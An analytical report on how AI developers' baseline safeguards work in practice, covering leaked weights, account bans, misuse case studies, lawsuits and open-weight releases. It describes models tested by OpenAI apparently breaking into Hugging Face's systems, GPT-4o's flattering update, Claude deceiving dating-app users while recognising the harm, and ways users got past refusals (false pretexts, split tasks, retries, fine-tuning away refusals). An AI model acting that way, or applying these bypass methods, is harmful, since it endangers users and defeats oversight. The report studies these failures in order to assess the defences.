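In the two cases involving weights, Meta and Mistral had given copies to people outside the company. One of those copies leaked in each case, so no hacker had to break into the developer. RAND cites these leaks as one certain and one arguable case of a leading model being permanently leaked. The ASL-2 Standard regulated copies of weights on Anthropic's own networks and called for reviews of suppliers' security, but unlike the ASL-3 Standard, it had no specific rule for copies held by partners.

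The other cases are mostly ordinary failures that a baseline is meant to prevent: an unprotected database, a weak supplier, a packaging mistake, and an employee who took files home. They suggest that the six parts of Anthropic's standard were aimed at the right problems, but they don't show how well such measures work, because nobody knows how many attacks the measures stopped.

The list is probably far from complete. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion that April, but the public learned of it from the press more than a year later. California's law requires developers to report stolen weights as a safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the great majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that there is no confirmed case of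 a hacker breaking into a leading developer and taking its weights.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic wrote its ASL-2 Security Standard to prevent people from gaining unauthorized access to its models, and none of its six parts was designed to stop a model from breaking into outside computers.

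## What use after release shows

Millions of people send a released model requests that no tester thought of. The developer can monitor part of this use, enforce its usage policy against the people it catches, and change the model when something goes wrong. Its reports on that work, along with lawsuits and regulators' investigations, are the best available evidence of how well baseline safeguards work outside testing.

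### How developers enforce their rules

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has instructed or trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several of them at once during a conversation. It also checks uploaded images by hash matching, which converts each image into a short code and searches for that code in a database of known child abuse material. Users can also report content, but this helps mainly when the model upsets or endangers them, since someone who uses it to write a scam letter has no reason to report the result.

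If Anthropic finds a violation, it can warn the user or suspend or close the account, and the user can appeal against a ban. At OpenAI, an automated system flags accounts, and staff decide whether the user broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described this process in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026).

Serious cases take longer to investigate because the same people often run many accounts. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims.

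A ban stops one account, but its owner may open another. Developers therefore also use what they learn to adjust their classifiers and train later models, which can protect against people they never caught.

### What the developer cannot see

Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their prompts and answers. Classifiers can still block messages in real time, but investigators have no history to review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a platform that used such an arrangement to hide its customers' requests. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

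The developer may also be wrong about who is using the model. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, so the traffic blended in with the key owners' own. Other users split their work into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread small tasks over several sessions.

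Sometimes the harm lies outside the conversation, as in a dating-app fraud that no capability threshold covers. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for at least 25,000 users, an average of up to 94 each. The studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play app, so a classifier could not detect the deception from a single exchange. In a few sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness, Claude's written reasoning did identify the harm, but Claude stayed in character. Refusal training failed in those conversations even though the warning signs were visible.

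An account ban can also come too late. One subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that closing the account did not affect the system, because it ran on local models.

### Ban counts

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

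The last figure is almost eight times the one before it, but misuse probably did not grow that much. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, and resellers open thousands of fake accounts. When Anthropic explained its count in August 2025, it mentioned only the usage policy, but since January 2026 it has also mentioned those other rules. Better detection would also raise the count, so if misuse halved while Anthropic became twice as good at catching it, the count would stay the same.

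Appeals give a rough idea of how often the company bans accounts by mistake. It granted about 1,500 of 36,000 appeals in late 2024 (4 per cent) and 42,000 of 398,000 in early 2026 (11 per cent). The reversals come to only 0.4 per cent of all 11.4 million bans, but people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal, so the error rate among genuine customers could be much higher.

Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. About 84 per cent came from hash matching of images users uploaded. This is good evidence that hash matching detects known material, but very little evidence about what the models themselves produce.

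### Threat reports

OpenAI and Google mostly publish case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams, covert influence operations and other abuses. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes these abuses as following long-standing tactics. In October 2025, OpenAI had already noticed criminals fitting AI into their existing work. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) adds that criminals increasingly combined several companies' models, so one developer may see only part of an operation.

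Google's threat intelligence group reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers used its Gemini models mainly for research and coding help, and had not gained new abilities from them. In November it described malware that queried a language model while running. It also reported that one user had got past Gemini's refusals by claiming to be in a hacking competition. Google said it had disabled accounts and used the cases to strengthen its classifiers and models.

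These reports cover only misuse that the developer caught and chose to publish. Anthropic warns that its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse." For a study of hackers' methods, Anthropic selected 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 because it had enough detail about them. It banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in half of that period.

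The reports therefore help readers learn how people misuse models, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. They do include some embarrassing failures, such as a surveillance case in which Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and another in which it complied over many sessions. A published failure proves that a weakness exists, just as a successful red-team attack does. But a selection of cases cannot support Anthropic's August 2025 claim that its measures were "generally effective".

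### A bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weaker models

One of the biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved only below-threshold models. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models' system cards place them under ASL-2.

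Such research can help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain, but it can also produce knowledge that would help someone create one. Anthropic did not claim that the researcher meant any harm. The plans were at a very early stage, and the company judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Anthropic discovered the work in May 2026 and banned the account. The researcher had evaded its regional restrictions by connecting through an American server and using an anonymous email address. Refusal training had not stopped the work, and monitoring revealed it only after weeks of use. The harm was limited mainly by the models' modest ability, which is what the if-then logic relies on below a threshold.

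That is some evidence for the approach, though it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how much its models helped. The finding that put both models under ASL-2 was also about people with only basic training, while this user was a scientist whose group probably had access to the virus. Anthropic says separately that neither model can do expert-level biology research.

Anthropic also sees the case as a success for the classifiers on its stronger models, because they forced the researcher to use weaker ones. If so, the baseline tier attracts some of the people whom stricter safeguards turn away. Wrongly placing a small model in that tier could then do more damage than one would expect from its ordinary customers. The company used its findings to improve the safeguards on its frontier models, but the report does not mention new classifiers for the two models the researcher had used.

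### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar over conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but decided it did not show the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led them to call the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban later that month.

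O'Leary does not name the model in the letter, but any model the account used before the ban was below the threshold. OpenAI first treated a released system as High capability in July 2025, and its system cards had rated GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini below High.

Detection worked in this case, but the measures that depended on it failed. OpenAI had software meant to recognise banned users who return, yet it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its rules for contacting the police more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, it would have reported the account. The company promised to get better at detecting returning users and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

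A lower bar for reporting users to the police would lead to more reports about harmless people, because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose 500 of 500 million users are planning one, and a screening system catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 450 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the flags would be false. Human reviewers can remove some of the false flags, but they have to make hard decisions from chats alone.

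The courts are now considering whether they made the right decision here. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits include victims' families, survivors and the local school district. They allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia's government also sued, as Moon (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

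In November OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss the cases. It argues that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product that can be defective. It also says that none of the more than 10,000 messages on one account mentioned the school. On 17 December the judge is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

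The public still knows little about what the model itself wrote. OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed, saying its release could harm the police investigation. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy regulator to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### GPT-4o's flattering update

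On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in a way that made its responses much too flattering and agreeable. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding a person for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

GPT-4o was below the dangerous-capability thresholds. In its August 2024 system card, OpenAI rated it Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The update did not give it a new dangerous capability, so a capability test would not have caught the problem. Even the persuasion tests, which OpenAI had dropped from its framework ten days before the update, measured whether the model could change people's political opinions, not whether it flattered them.

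OpenAI explained the mistake in early May. It had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and the new reward weakened the older one that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to confirm this and went ahead with the release.

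The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that had caused it. OpenAI admitted that it should have listened to the testers. It promised to add tests for flattery, let some users try updates early, and block a release over problems with a model's personality or reliability even if the test results were good.

Other developers test for this too. Anthropic had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on seven of them.

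### Lawsuits over self-harm

On 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after long conversations with GPT-4o. Zane Shamblin, 23, died in July, well after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. If their parents' accounts are right, GPT-4o was dangerous both before the update and after its withdrawal.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and Shamblin's in November. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) describes a later complaint by the state of Oregon that includes both cases. Oregon alleges that ChatGPT gave Raine practical help, offered to help write a suicide note and discouraged him from leaving signs that might have led someone to stop him. It also alleges that ChatGPT responded to Shamblin's final messages with approval.

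These are allegations, and the plaintiffs chose which messages to quote. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use. The first claim suggests that the training worked some of the time. But a usage policy can do little here, because a rule against discussing self-harm does not protect a user in crisis who breaks it.

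In August 2025, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. The company then introduced parental controls, began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

After families sued OpenAI, state governments did too. Florida sued first, eight more states followed on 14 October 2026, and Oregon filed on 17 November. Freedom Bunker reports that Oregon wants civil penalties and at least $2.035 billion, an amount it must justify at trial. Oregon accuses the company of negligence and of misleading parents about safety, among other claims. According to the complaint, until August 2026 a child over 13 could sign up without proof of a parent's consent, and younger children could open accounts because OpenAI did not verify their age.

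Oregon also cites a test of the teenage version of ChatGPT by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The group sent it more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases, ChatGPT did not suggest a hotline, a professional or any other source of help. The test is better evidence about current safeguards than the earlier deaths are, because outsiders ran it on the current product, but it doesn't show how often real teenagers get such answers.

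No developer publishes a rate of harm per use. OpenAI came closest in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the figure measures how many people in danger use ChatGPT, and many of them would have been in danger even if they hadn't used it. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these people and how they would have fared without ChatGPT.

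### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Users soon asked it to undress women, and in some cases children, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but its filters let many of the requests through. No developer's dangerous-capability thresholds cover the abilities needed to make such pictures.

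Because the images were public, outsiders could estimate how common the problem was, which they can't do with private chats. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million (65 per cent) were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group did not study the requests, so its estimate includes an unknown number of images of consenting or imaginary people.

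On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but did not stop them. About a week later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. They still got sexualised images from 45 of their first 55 prompts, although they had often told Grok that the person had not consented.

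Governments reacted faster than they usually do to AI. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. These regulators relied on laws about online platforms, privacy and sexual images, which apply no matter how capable the model is.

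### Present harm and catastrophic harm

Some critics see such cases as proof that capability thresholds draw attention away from damage that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made a similar argument in March 2023, before any developer had published thresholds. They wrote that an open letter about the dangers of powerful AI ignored present harms such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. The GPT-4o case partly supports this criticism, because OpenAI had tests for help with biological weapons but none for flattery in the model that most of its users talked to.

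Defenders of the thresholds reply that the gravest risks are far greater than the others. According to CBS News, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". If that is even slightly likely, developers have good reason to give catastrophic risks special treatment. Strict safeguards are also expensive and block legitimate work. If filters restricted conversations about sadness or sex as tightly as the strictest ones restrict those about viruses, they would turn away many people who need help.

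Talking about catastrophic AI risks does not seem to make the public care less about everyday harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risks became more worried about them but stayed just as concerned about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, but a company's managers might still neglect one problem while working on another.

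The reply justifies reserving the most expensive safeguards for the most dangerous models, but not a weak baseline. Adam Raine needed a model that stayed reliable in long conversations, and the women in Grok's pictures needed a filter that enforced an existing rule. A developer can provide both without lowering any threshold. Better protection of model weights or a filter for weapons research would not have helped them. Baseline measures may still compete with these safeguards for staff and money, but outsiders can't tell how much because developers publish little about how they divide their safety budgets.

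## Models released with open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Open-weight releases therefore show how much protection the other baseline measures provide.

### Which measures survive

| Measure | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | It stays in the weights, but anyone with a copy can remove it |
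| Classifiers | They work only if the person running the model installs them |
| Usage policy | The developer can rarely see a breach and may have no legal right to act on one |
| Monitoring and account bans | They end, except on services that a company runs for others |
| Updates and withdrawal | The developer can publish a new version but can't recall the old one |
| Security of the weights | It has nothing left to protect |
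| External red-teaming | It becomes easier, but fixes reach only people who download them |
| Model card | It stays on the download page but may not follow altered copies |
| Filtering of training data | It stays in the weights and is harder to undo than refusal training |

Refusal training still helps the many users who never alter the model. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released. They were worse than o4-mini at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. On one such test, gpt-oss-120b scored 78 per cent and o4-mini scored 92 per cent.

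OpenAI warned that some businesses building on gpt-oss would need to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's products. But a business can train the model further to resist the jailbreaks it encounters, so the freedom to alter a model can also make it safer.

People who want to use open-weight models to cause harm face few obstacles. On AI-generated child sexual abuse material, Kale and colleagues write that moderation is not feasible for open models, and that users can get around built-in filters and easily reverse safety training.

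### Why the finding must cover altered copies

Before releasing weights, a developer has to show that the model would stay below every capability threshold after any modification someone could realistically make. An attacker might remove the model's refusals, add skills through further training, or both. People with no bad intentions could also add dangerous skills, since training a model for ordinary biology research could make it more useful to someone building a weapon.

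*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm from how often the released version refused requests. In the paper's own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on long written questions about making biological threats because it declined to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the level OpenAI had set for human experts.

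The finding also has to hold after release, so it must allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. A developer that discovers a mistake in a closed model can add a filter the same day, but with an open model it can only warn people.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made altered versions of gpt-oss-120b before its release and kept them private. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They tried to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in hacking. They made no version for AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from High capability in that area.

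They then compared the altered versions with human experts, open models from other companies, and o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The table combines the biology results from the paper and the model card.

| Biology test | Expert level | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology problems | 40% (average) | Above |
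| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

In the paper, the altered model beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then a leading open model.

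The version altered for hacking improved little. It scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so on a live system.

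OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High capability in either field. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model scored about as well as gpt-oss on most tests.

This was a much harder test than counting refusals. The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI altered only its own model and the others might have scored higher with the same treatment. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and that restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out might have produced further gains.

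OpenAI had already warned that o3 was close to the biology threshold. A model that roughly matches o3 is therefore below the threshold by only a small margin, and OpenAI could not add safeguards to downloaded copies if that margin disappeared.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online. It declined an urgent request to apply a stronger testing setup to every evaluation because it expected little gain.

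METR (2025) later published its own account. METR made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its urgent ones. But the review was narrow, because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says this did not change its conclusions.

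METR's main criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. This matters because o3 had already passed the expert level on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore seems to depend heavily on its difficulty with laboratory procedures, and outsiders can't tell how much improvement there would have changed the decision.

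METR also pointed out that a biology company with more money than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result. An attacker could then start from that improved copy. Open release makes this possible, but OpenAI's attack scenario left it out, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider it.

### Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters. Compressed versions run on a good home computer. According to the model's card, meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Muse Glimmer falls outside the definition of frontier AI in Meta's current safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the model Meta distilled it from.

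Meta nonetheless assessed Glimmer as a precaution, and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas the framework covers. It tested the model in biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks and loss of control, it inferred the ratings from those of Muse Spark, which is broadly stronger. Muse Spark's ratings apply to Glimmer only if they describe Muse Spark without any protections that Glimmer's users can remove. Meta's report on Muse Spark, for instance, covers the company's security for the weights, which no longer applies once a developer publishes them.

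The card compares Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size and with Kimi K3, a larger open model from Moonshot AI.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology problems | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
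| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, because it was about as capable as similar models and weaker than larger ones that people could already download. The scores mostly support this. The closest result is on laboratory procedures, where Muse Glimmer clearly beat the two models of its size and came within 2 points of Kimi K3. OpenAI's judgement of gpt-oss depended on the same kind of skill.

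Unlike OpenAI, Meta does not report in Muse Glimmer's card any test of a copy altered to cause harm. The omission is easier to defend because Muse Glimmer is small and trails Kimi K3 on every test. But the comparison can't show that Kimi K3 is far enough below a dangerous level, and if it isn't, trailing it is less reassuring.

Meta's card also shows that updates after an open release depend on users downloading them. Early copies came with a faulty template that could give the model conflicting instructions about how hard to reason. Meta corrected it and asked users to download the files again. That is enough for a minor bug, but someone who prefers an old version because it has a safety flaw will keep it.

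### What the cards tell later users

Many people get an open model from someone who has altered it, so they depend on documentation passed along by several parties. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence, but only 376 had specific safety information and only 106 had a card or licence that mentioned a usage policy.

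The researchers also searched the cards for terms linked to 12 kinds of risk. Terms from the information security list appeared for 288 models, terms from the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear list for 256, and terms from the harmful bias list for 183. These counts are generous because the lists include everyday words. For example, a card that only praised a model's "capabilities" would count towards the first two totals.

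The wording depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Such differences are unsurprising, since a company often reuses text across a family of models, and Qwen models made up 19 per cent of the sample. The number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation, so a model's popularity does not indicate how well its developer has documented the risks.

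Chae and colleagues also found that a separate usage policy may have little legal force when a model has a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and share it for almost any purpose. About 61 per cent of the models had permissive licences. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. DeepSeek includes restrictions, such as one on military use, in its own licence for some models, but it releases its distilled models under the permissive MIT licence, together with the terms of the original models.

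According to Chae and colleagues, people who build on an open model need to know which other models influenced it, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it responded to realistic misuse. Their proposed "safety card" also includes how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, and an instruction to test the model again after altering it. They want developers to combine the card with standard usage policies and licences that incorporate those policies.

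The proposal would help an honest company choose a model and avoid passing on a weakness. It would do little to stop someone who ignores the licence. The researchers partly concede this when they suggest that hosting sites remove models linked to repeated misuse. They leave it to future studies to measure whether better documents and licences reduce misuse.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This protection remains after the weights are released, and an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just removing its refusals.

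The strongest evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, while safeguards added after the main training failed with less than a tenth as much. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. These models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

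OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some of the general biology data. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. This suggests that reducing the general data had little effect, but it does not test the filter for hazardous material, because o4-mini's training data had also been filtered to some extent. Web browsing also accounted for part of the altered model's improvement in biology, which fits the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues identified.

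Filtering is harder for images because a model can combine harmless things it has learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none showing both. The models could still produce blonde people in glasses. Similarly, a model trained without any abusive images might still combine what it learned about children with what it learned about adult pornography.

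### How wide should the margin be?

Supporters of open release can point to benefits that closed models don't offer. Researchers can examine the weights directly. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's written reasoning to look good, so that others could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Security teams can test their defences with one without asking its developer for permission. Businesses that build on an open model can't lose access to it because of a commercial dispute.

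These are strong reasons to release the weights of a model well below the thresholds. If people can already download something as capable, keeping another model closed denies honest users these benefits and barely hinders an attacker. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in July 2024, recommending that the government monitor open models for danger but not yet restrict them.

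The case for a wider margin starts with how long a mistake can last. Suppose a developer discovers after three months that a model is more dangerous than it thought. The developer can then restrict a closed model, which limits the exposure to three months. If the weights are public and people use them for three years, the exposure lasts 12 times as long. Better open models may make the old one irrelevant sooner, but they would be at least as dangerous.

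Judging each release only by what it adds can miss a large cumulative increase in capability. SecureBio first found the altered gpt-oss generally more capable than DeepSeek's R1-0528. While OpenAI was still testing, two stronger open models appeared, and OpenAI used them to support its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. If each new model beats the best existing one by 3 points on a test, ten releases raise the score by 30 points, though every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little.

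Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. That seems right, and it requires a limit that stays fixed when a rival releases a stronger model. Developers would also need to publish that limit in advance and test altered copies of their models against it, so that outsiders could see how far below it the models fell, though nobody has established how large a margin is enough.

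Keeping open models further below a weapons threshold would not address everyday abuse. An image model that is no help in making weapons can still let someone turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude on a home computer. X could restrict Grok after the public complained, but the developer of an open model has to prevent such uses before release, mainly through its choice of training data.
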